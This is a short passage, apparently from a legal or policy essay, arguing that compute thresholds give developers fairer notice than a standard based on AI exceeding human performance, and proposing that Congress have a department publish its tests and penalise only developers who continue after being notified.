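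A developer can estimate the number of operations before a run begins, so a compute threshold gives fair notice. It is much harder to say when a system exceeds human performance in most domains. The answer depends on the people, domains and tests chosen, and a developer may not know it until training ends. Prosecutors would have to prove recklessness, which would protect a developer that had no reason to expect such performance, but they would still need a definition of it. Congress could solve most of the problem by having the department publish its tests and by punishing only developers that continue after the department tells them their system qualifies.
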